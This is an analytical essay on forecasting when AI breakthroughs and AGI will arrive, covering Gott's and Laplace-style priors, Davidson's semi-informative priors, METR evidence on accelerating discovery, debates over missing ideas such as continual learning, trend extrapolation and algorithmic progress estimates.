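Some of the spread is justified because the rows cover different events. The second and third rows cover only an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning, while the others cover any advance that would make the list. But the last two rows cover the same kind of event and use the same list, and moving the start from 1967 to 2010 more than doubles the three-year chance. Adding the imaginary event would raise the chances in those two rows to 22% and 50%.

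The reason is that the list has a 43-year gap. If four advances had arrived at a constant rate between 1967 and 2026, the chance of all four falling in the last 16 years would be $(16/59)^4$, or about 0.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the gap prompted the test. Still, either the rate of breakthroughs has risen a lot or the list is less complete for earlier decades, and probably both. Alexander was listing the advances that led to today's chatbots, so he left out the convolutional networks of 1989, which a history of computer vision would certainly include. For a three-year forecast, the record since 2010 seems the better guide, because the field of the 1970s had far fewer researchers and much slower computers. But that record may overrate recent work, and a list written in 2046 might leave out some of the entries from 2022 and 2024.

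### When other knowledge should count

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his first paper about it appeared in 1993. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% range. But that range is extremely wide, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the transformer, it runs from under three months to 351 years. Ord shows that such estimates are well calibrated for any set of lifespans if people make them at every age, but that they can still be very inaccurate, like those of a forecaster who gives 50% to every question.

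Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes the stronger objection that Gott's argument works only for someone who knows that a thing is in progress but not how old it is. Once you know its age, your prediction should depend on how long you already thought such things last, excluding lifespans shorter than that age. Gott's formula then holds only if you have no idea of the relevant timescale. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008.

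Caves's baseball example is closer to waiting for a breakthrough. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that each of the 30 teams has an equal chance every year gives 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second method is clearly better because it accounts for the number of teams competing.

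Nobody knows machine learning's equivalent of the number of teams. We do know some timescales, such as the months needed to train a large model and the years needed to train a researcher. They don't determine when a new idea will come, but they make a wait of several centuries less plausible than the formula implies.

The timing of the question can also bias the estimate. Gott warns that a guest at a wedding can't use his formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. Similarly, someone who used the formula on the day OpenAI released o1 to predict the next breakthrough would have got a median wait of zero. A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests that the formula can also overestimate the wait. If the number of people interested in AI's timing grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of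 the wait, so a typical one should expect a shorter wait than the formula gives. But this argument depends on the same idea of a random observer that Caves criticises.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) builds outside knowledge into Laplace's rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

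Davidson thinks this is too high because of what the rule assumes at the beginning. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, $1/X$. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next $m$ trials after $n$ failures is

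$$\frac{m}{X+n-1+m}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $X$ is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036. In effect, he adds about 300 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones.

He chose 300 by considering what chance of success he would give similarly ambitious technologies in the first year of work, such as those that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable and called such choices highly subjective. This choice affects the AGI forecast more than any other input because there are no past successes to outweigh it. It should affect forecasts of the next breakthrough less, since several have already happened.

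Davidson also questioned the use of calendar years, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do. He tried defining a trial in two other ways, as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far and as a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest AI systems. His estimates for AGI by 2036, starting the count in 1956, were as follows.

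| A trial is | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The second and third rows are higher because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, which puts more trials before 2036. Weighing the definitions together and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, and these gave similar results.

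Davidson's percentages help to explain when the rate of breakthroughs would be constant. Suppose each doubling of total effort has the same chance of producing a breakthrough. Going from one thousand to two thousand researcher-years then has the same chance as going from two thousand to four thousand, or from four thousand to eight thousand. Breakthroughs take more and more effort to find, but if total effort doubles every five years, they still arrive at a constant rate. The rate falls if growth in effort slows, and rises if AI systems add a great deal of effort.

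Alexander makes a similar argument informally. He thinks discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made, but that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this. Because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI systems can increasingly contribute to it, he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

### Whether discoveries are speeding up

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares public records of discovery in several fields. Some show ideas getting harder to find. One record tracks the exponent in the best proven limit on how many operations it takes to multiply two large matrices. Mathematicians lowered it from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six further improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning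 and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. A 2013 analysis found that some programs of this kind had roughly doubled in speed every year.

The chess program Stockfish has not slowed down in the same way. Its developers have raised its rating on fixed hardware by about 50 points a year since 2013, for a total of about 675. So a field can improve steadily for more than a decade, but this is not a general rule.

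Another issue is that AI does some of the research, and by mid-2026 it was already adding a lot of labour. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were more than doubling what an individual Anthropic researcher could do.

The clearest effect on discoveries is in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But METR found that the counts for more serious categories of flaw generally grew less. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of newly disclosed flaws was 45% higher in the first half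 of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited was only 10% higher. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so this gap may shrink.

In mathematics, monthly preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a count of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that AI papers had multiplied faster than those in other fields, but papers did not seem to contain more results. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration. Problems on the much longer list posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős appear to be getting solved faster, but METR found it hard to establish a reliable historical rate for comparison.

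METR's third group, optimisation, is the closest to machine learning. It contains seven records of people making a program or method more efficient, including Gurobi, Stockfish and the matrix exponent. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration. METR found this puzzling, because in January researchers had used a simple AI system to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR suggests that people may be spending far more on using AI to find security flaws than on optimisation, that optimisation may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their best methods secret. If secrecy is the main reason, a change in the rate of breakthroughs will appear late in the public record.

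### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The ideas behind one of the seven records, the NanoGPT speedrun, can be examined more closely. The speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified all 77 speed records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

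Shallow ideas, such as changing a setting or upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which needed some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the competition 1.6 times.

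These figures understate the importance of deep ideas. Record 12 made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a new software tool for computing attention efficiently. METR classed the change as shallow because the contributor mostly switched to the tool, but someone else had already done the difficult work of building it. A field can keep improving for a long time by using up a stock of earlier inventions, so steady progress doesn't show that breakthroughs are arriving steadily.

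Some evidence suggests that breakthroughs haven't stopped. Only one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, but a third of the later ones did. The early idea was Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. METR called Muon a breakthrough because it was so widely adopted. Record 58 introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent, and METR rated it deep. It could still turn out to be a breakthrough, but other developers have had much less time to adopt it.

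AI agents shared the credit for four of the 77 records, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One agent did notice that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. Most of the recent human records were no deeper, so we can't conclude from four cases that agents have shallower ideas than people. We also don't know how many failed attempts preceded each success, or how much the human partners contributed.

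None of this measures how fast breakthroughs in machine learning now arrive, but we can calculate how much a change in the rate would matter. If the rate from now on is $r$ times what it was, $t$ future years count as $rt$ past ones, and Gott's formula becomes $a/(a+rt)$. If AI doubled the rate, the chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years would rise from 25% to 40%. If the rate halved because ideas had become harder to find, the chance would drop to 14%. The speedrun is not a good reason to expect the rate to halve, and the results from security and mathematics make some increase plausible, so 25% is more likely to be too low than too high.

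## Counting the ideas still missing

Waiting-time formulas treat the next breakthrough as one event, but people who forecast human-level AI often have in mind a number of breakthroughs still needed. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes Hassabis as saying in January that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". Turning such a count into a date also requires knowing how fast the right ideas arrive and whether the count is complete.

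### The Median Group's model

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, turned this kind of claim into a calculation. Its model assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights, meaning new understanding that makes systems more capable without extra resources. GPT-3 wouldn't count, since its main change was size. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes the method in a review of AGI forecasts. It has four steps:

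1. List the past insights that mattered at least as much as the LSTM.
2. Fit a straight line to the running total since 1945. Its slope, $r$, is the number of insights per year.
3. Guess the fraction $f$ of the necessary insights that people have already found.
4. Work out how many are left and divide by $r$.

If people have found $N$ insights so far, the total needed is $N/f$, and the wait $W$ for the rest is

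$$W = \frac{N}{r}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}$$

We can estimate $N/r$, the time it would take to find all past insights again at the modern rate, from the historical data, but we have to guess $f$. If we assume for simplicity that the count started from zero in 1945, $N/r$ is 81 years in 2026. The date then depends on the guess for $f$ as follows.

| Guessed fraction already found | Further wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
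| 10% | 729 years | 2755 |
| 50% | 81 years | 2107 |
| 80% | 20 years | 2046 |
| 90% | 9 years | 2035 |
| 95% | 4 years | 2030 |
| 99% | 10 months | 2027 |

An increase of five percentage points, from 90% to 95%, halves the wait. We can't use the historical record to choose between the rows, because the list of past insights would look the same whether four or four hundred more were still to come.

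The starting year also matters. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the Median Group's list goes back to Han Dynasty China. Insights from before 1945 increase $N$ without changing $r$. If they made up a fifth of the list, every wait in the table would be 25% longer than without them.

Users of the model can replace the single guess with a probability distribution. One option is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the total exceeds some number falls as a power of that number. Write $T$ for $N/r$ and $\alpha$ for the power. Given that the insights found so far haven't been enough, the chance that they still won't be enough after $t$ more years is

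$$\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is Gott's formula again, with a count of insights in place of a thing's age. Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. Setting $\alpha$ to about 0.23 and $T$ to 73 years, the time from 1945 to 2018, reproduces all three probabilities to within a percentage point. With the same $T$ and an $\alpha$ of 1, the chance by 2050 would be 30% and the median would be 2091. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore moves the median by more than a thousand years, and it is no easier to justify than a guess at $f$.

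When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models of AI timelines by how much they trusted each, this one got 3%, while a model based on the computing power of brains and evolution got 50%. They mainly doubted the straight line. Insights may come more slowly as researchers use up the easy ones, or faster as more people and money enter the field. A straight line since 1945 also seems a poor fit to a field that has grown as fast as AI has since 2010. But a better line wouldn't fix the more basic problem, which is $f$.

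### Arithmetic for one, two or five ideas

A forecaster who says two breakthroughs are still missing avoids guessing a fraction but still has to estimate how often breakthroughs happen. If researchers find missing ideas at random times, averaging one every four years, the chance of finding a single missing idea within $t$ years is $1-e^{-t/4}$, which is 63% for four years.

If two ideas are missing and nobody can start on the second until they have the first, the field needs two arrivals in a row. The chance of no arrivals in four years is $e^{-1}$, and the chance of exactly one is also $e^{-1}$, so the chance of at least two is

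$$1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 26\%$$

If separate groups can look for both ideas at once, each at the full rate, the chance is $0.63^2$, or 40%. The gap between the two cases widens as the number of ideas grows.

| Ideas missing | In sequence, 4 years | In parallel, 4 years | In sequence, 10 years | In parallel, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% | 71% | 84% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 46% | 77% |
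| 5 | 0.4% | 10% | 11% | 65% |

The figures in the parallel columns are optimistic because they are calculated as if looking for a second idea took no researchers away from the first. If a fixed group of researchers splits its time between two problems, and everyone moves to the other once one is solved, the chance of solving both within four years falls back to 26%.

The rate of one every four years is a bit faster than the rate implied by Scott Alexander's list of landmarks since 2010, which counts any big advance. A forecaster who says that AGI needs two *particular* ideas can't assume that the next two breakthroughs will be those two. If only half of all breakthroughs fill a gap on the forecaster's list, the rate halves, and the chance of getting at least one needed idea within four years drops from 63% to 39%. On the other hand, one idea might fill both gaps.

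### Lists of what is missing

Hassabis has given several versions of his list. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a January 2025 interview in which he named "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory". He added that models were strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that the remaining breakthroughs were things like continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the text a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He left open whether scaling up existing methods would be enough, but said that if pushed he would bet that new ideas were needed. He was sure that large models like today's would be part of the answer, and rejected Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

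That list has at least four items, but Hassabis refers to "one or two" breakthroughs. He presumably expects some of the items to share a solution or to be solved by ordinary engineering. In the arithmetic above, the chance of finding every missing idea within four years is 63% if one is missing and 2% if four must be found in sequence, so it would help to know which items he thinks share a solution.

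Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have changed much more than his list of missing ideas. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him in the spring as saying "there still might be one or 2 things missing". *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reported that by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. If the number of missing ideas stayed the same, he must have come to expect them to be found about three times as fast.

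There are other explanations. 24matins attributes Hassabis's confidence partly to progress in AI agents, and adds that he has admitted using a more urgent tone to get governments and economists to pay attention. His target may also have become easier. In January he defined AGI as having every human cognitive ability, including Einstein's ability to invent a new theory of physics, and he also wanted physical skills. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the October version as human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities", though this could be a loose paraphrase, since Hassabis still proposed an "Einstein Test" for it.

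The AI Corner summarised Hassabis's spring interview under a heading that called the design of AGI "90% solved", a figure that seems to be the newsletter's own. In the Median Group's model, 90% would mean AGI in about 2035, well after the date Hassabis was giving by then.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, raised ten concerns about it and wrote that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. His concerns included its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with open-ended inference, and its reliance on a world that stays largely the same. The list can't be read as a count of ten missing ideas, and Marcus didn't offer it as one.

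Many researchers have shared the general view without giving a number. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence for missing breakthroughs than it looks, because someone could give that answer whether they expect to need a new paradigm or just another modest step like the one from chatbots to reasoning models.

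Other people are openly unsure. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, suggests that the missing pieces may include memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, then concedes that all of these are debatable and that "I dunno what's missing, but something is". Its evidence is that AI still can't do a lot of things, which is a reasonable basis for believing in a gap but not for estimating how many ideas are needed to close it.

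### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning, a system's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after deployment, is on more of these lists than anything else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also singled it out at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes the everyday version of the problem, which is that a language model normally doesn't retain what you explain to it from one conversation to the next. Second Thoughts compares current models to new employees who do all their work "in their first hour on the job".

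Developers can't just keep training a neural network, because training it on a new task tends to make it much worse at the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a network can't learn continual learning by imitating people. Pretraining is a form of imitation, since the network learns to predict what a person would write next. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anything new has to come in through the context window. If a person spends a year learning an unfamiliar subject, what they write at the end depends on how their brain changed during that year. To predict that writing from what the person knew at the start, the network would have to work out the effects of a year of study without changing its own weights.

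For example, a network could learn to copy the moves of a chess program that is still improving. But to copy how that program will play after another million games, the network would have to work out what the program would learn from those games, which amounts to doing the training. A commenter suggested that a model might manage this by inference from a long enough context. Byrnes replied that inference is only as good as the hypotheses it can consider, and that the true one is "WAY outside the hypothesis space, regardless of context size".

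One reply is that learning within the context window may go far enough. GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples, and an agent can keep notes and read them later. Second Thoughts expresses doubt that this will work for large projects, because longer contexts are expensive and models can't consolidate some memories and set others aside until they're needed, as people can. The objection about cost may weaken, since costs in AI tend to fall. The objection about memory is closer to Byrnes's point.

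Another reply is that current models don't learn only by imitation. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, and if a task is long enough that a model can succeed only by learning along the way, rewards should eventually favour models that do. The practical obstacle is how little information this training provides. Second Thoughts estimates that it yields roughly one bit per attempt, namely whether the model succeeded. That is tolerable when an attempt takes minutes, but a project that takes a month would yield only about one bit a month.

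The most direct reply to Byrnes is that ordinary code could collect a model's experience after deployment and update its weights at intervals. Byrnes allows that this might work, but says the learning would then come from the training code, not from imitation. That seems right, but it makes his argument much less useful for predicting dates. Forecasters want to know whether continual learning requires a breakthrough, and even if he is right about imitation, AI companies could get it from a retraining loop built out of familiar parts.

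Hassabis sees a precedent in DeepMind's game-playing systems, which learned on top of what they already knew, but he told Kantrowitz that it "remains to be seen" whether such techniques extend to the messier real world. One popular plan is to have copies of a model learn every job and then merge what they learn. Second Thoughts objects that a copy trained as an accountant and a copy trained as a therapist will have changed in different ways, that nobody knows whether the two can be combined, and that the accountant copy will also have absorbed its clients' secrets.

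Continual learning may also require more than one missing idea. A system that learns continually has to pick up new skills from very few examples and keep its old ones. Second Thoughts points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions. A method that prevented forgetting wouldn't close that gap. If the two problems need separate ideas in sequence, a forecaster who counted continual learning as one idea and gave it 63% at the rate above should have given it 26%.

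Progress during 2026 is hard to judge. In January Google released a feature called Personal Intelligence, which Hassabis described as "baby steps". He wanted a deeper technique that "actually changes the model over time" instead of putting a user's data in the context window, and said that nobody had worked out how to do it. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method to help language models retain knowledge as they learn continually. In late October, 24matins still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the obstacles to AGI, although it took the list from an interview Hassabis gave in April.

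The missing ideas are hard to count partly because nobody has agreed on what would count as success. One possible test is to have a model work at a single company for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same written notes. If the experienced model did the work clearly better and was no worse at other tasks, it would have learned something lasting. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes asking forecasters about continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and creative idea generation separately, instead of about AGI as a whole. Their answers could be scored with tests like the six-month comparison.

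### Gaps that appear and gaps that close

The same post criticizes Hassabis for seeming not to know the full list himself. He may not, because some gaps become noticeable only after others are filled. Second Thoughts gives an example from SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference its author attended in the 1980s and 1990s. Every year the films there gained something that had been missing, such as shadows or diffuse lighting, and looked astonishingly real. A year later, after a new algorithm for hair, the previous year's hair looked cartoonish, though nobody had complained about it while the shadows were wrong.

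GPT-5 is an AI example of a gap that nobody could have listed before reasoning models existed, because earlier models did not have to choose whether to use a long chain of reasoning. GPT-5 makes that choice for each question, and many users reported at its launch that it often chose badly.

We can estimate what hidden gaps do to a forecast. Suppose that only one gap is visible, but that each time researchers close a gap there is a probability $q$ that they discover another one behind it. The total wait then behaves like the wait for a single idea that arrives at $(1-q)$ times the usual rate, and the chance of finishing within four years is

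$$1-e^{-(1-q)}$$

If $q$ is one half, the chance is 39% instead of 63%. With two visible gaps in sequence, it falls from 26% to 9%. It's hard to see how anyone could measure $q$, but the history of AI suggests it isn't close to zero.

The opposite objection is that supposed gaps keep closing without a new paradigm. Chain-of-thought prompting closed part of the gap in reasoning without any change to the models. Reasoning models closed much more of it, but they are still transformers with a new stage of training. This can also happen quickly. Wiblin (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". No new paradigm had arrived in between. Wiblin had recorded a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but by the time he published it, opinion was already shifting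 back toward shorter ones.

This objection matters because it raises the probability that nothing is missing. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to no missing ideas, 30% to one, and 60% to two in sequence. If an idea arrives every four years on average, the chance of having everything within four years is 45%. If the forecaster moves 30 points from two ideas to none because of the record of closed gaps, the chance rises to 67%. Neither figure includes the engineering time needed afterward.

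Sceptics answer that closing some gaps doesn't show that the rest will close in the same way. Search engines could suddenly produce a great poem on request, and anyone who lumped all abilities together might have extrapolated from that huge jump to general intelligence. Sceptics argue that people who said "language models will never do X" were wrong about X but may still be right that something is missing. Their opponents reply that a gap nobody can measure is a weak argument, and ask whether the missing quality is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. If it's a matter of degree, they want to see a measurement on which models have stopped improving. This seems a fair request, and sceptics who keep replacing one X with another ought to lose some credibility each time.

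Messy work, where the goals are vague and other people are involved, is probably the best candidate for such a measurement. Wiblin considers the difference between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The experiments on it are still small and odd, and include simulated vending machine businesses, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If models got steadily better at running the café as they improved at coding, the case for a missing idea would be much weaker. If they kept failing at the café for years while their scores on clean tasks rose, sceptics would have the measurement their opponents asked for.

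## Extrapolating a trend without naming the next idea

A forecaster who can't list the missing ideas can still measure how fast AI has been improving and assume the rate will continue. Past progress also depended on ideas nobody had named beforehand, and they arrived often enough to keep the trend going.

### How curves that level off can add up to a straight line

Most methods improve quickly for a while and then run out. Suppose each new method adds 1 point to some measure of performance in its first year, 3 in its second, 4 in its third, 2 in its fourth, and nothing after that. If a new method appears every two years, starting in year 1, the gains overlap like this:

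| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | | | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | | | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each method levels off, but the total rises by 5 points a year. At the end of year 6, someone who counts only methods A, B and C will predict gains of 4 points in year 7, 2 in year 8 and none after that. Someone who extends the trend in the total will correctly predict 5 points a year, without knowing anything about method D.

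This extrapolation works only if new methods keep coming at the usual rate. If method D and its successors came two years late, the gain over years 7 to 10 would be 10 points instead of 20. The methods also need to produce gains of similar size. If D's gain were five times as large, the total over those years would rise to 60 points. Finally, the gains have to add up, which they may not do when a new method replaces an old one.

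The number of methods matters too. If equal-sized ideas arrive at random, averaging $N$ per decade, a decade's total typically differs from the average by a fraction $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 10% for 100 ideas and 50% for four. When the ideas differ in size, and idea $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the total, we can replace $N$ with an effective number of ideas,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

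which equals the real number when all the shares are the same. One dominant idea makes it small, however many minor ones there are.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined how often trends jump, using 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a machine scored 600 units five years ago and scores had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that scores 800 delivers 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if they judged that the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

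| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. These frequencies are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for trends that might contain jumps. The group treats them as a loose upper bound.

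*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. One was the atomic bomb. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Another was the *Great Eastern*, an 1850s ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. It was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better. So the size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve the forecaster was extending.

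The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When they could fly that far, the record speed roughly quadrupled. A forecaster could have seen this coming by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not by extending the record for liners. Grace had expected jumpy narrow trends to average out into smooth broad ones, but cases like this made her doubt it.

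Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the late 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump shouldn't assume that progress will return to its old rate.

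Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years or more. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. This somewhat supports extrapolation, since deep learning was a paradigm shift and still didn't produce a ten-year jump. But the AlexNet comparison relied on only two years of earlier contest results, and ten years is a high threshold in AI, where even a five-year jump would ruin most forecasts.

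Jumps may also be less common in the measures that AI developers care about most. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.3 for measures closer to a product's main purpose, though the second figure comes from only six trends. Pretraining loss seems more like the second kind of measure, because developers work hard to reduce it directly.

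### How few ideas account for the gains

Researchers usually measure the combined effect of new training methods by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance, which they call algorithmic progress. Multiplying training compute by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute, so a method that triples efficiency raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips would.

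Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. They attributed about 20% of nine years' gains to the transformer, measured on a log scale because gains multiply. That leaves 80% for other ideas, so the smoothing argument could still work well.

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different breakdown when they tested the ideas individually and extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, of which the transformer supplied 72%, Chinchilla scaling 16%, and everything else about 12%. Chinchilla scaling corrected the advice in Kaplan's 2020 paper, which had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow together. With those shares, the effective number of ideas is about 1.8,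 so by the formula above, progress over a similar period would typically differ from the average by about 75%.

A single idea could make the trend look smooth by producing a new gain every year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

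A forecaster who starts from the transformer's own scaling law and then adds the historical rate of algorithmic progress may be counting the switch to transformers twice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats algorithms' dependence on scale as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

The breakdown extrapolates a long way from very small models, although the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% either way. It also leaves out better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data matters a great deal, because developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and train on the output of stronger models. Those are many separate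 improvements, so including them would make the smoothing argument look better.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches it and cost $73 to train. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips. No single factor dominates, but the comparison leaves out the largest idea, the transformer, because GPT-2 already used it.

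The overall rate is also very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that AI systems can complete to infer a gain of about 3.5 times a year. This measure includes gains from training after pretraining. The Epoch AI essay guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over five years, that interval compounds to a gain of between 32 times and about 300 million times.

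### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this kind of extrapolation to forecast human-level AI. In her report, known as biological anchors, she estimated the compute needed to train such a system by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected growth in spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could afford that much effective compute. Her median forecast was about 2050.

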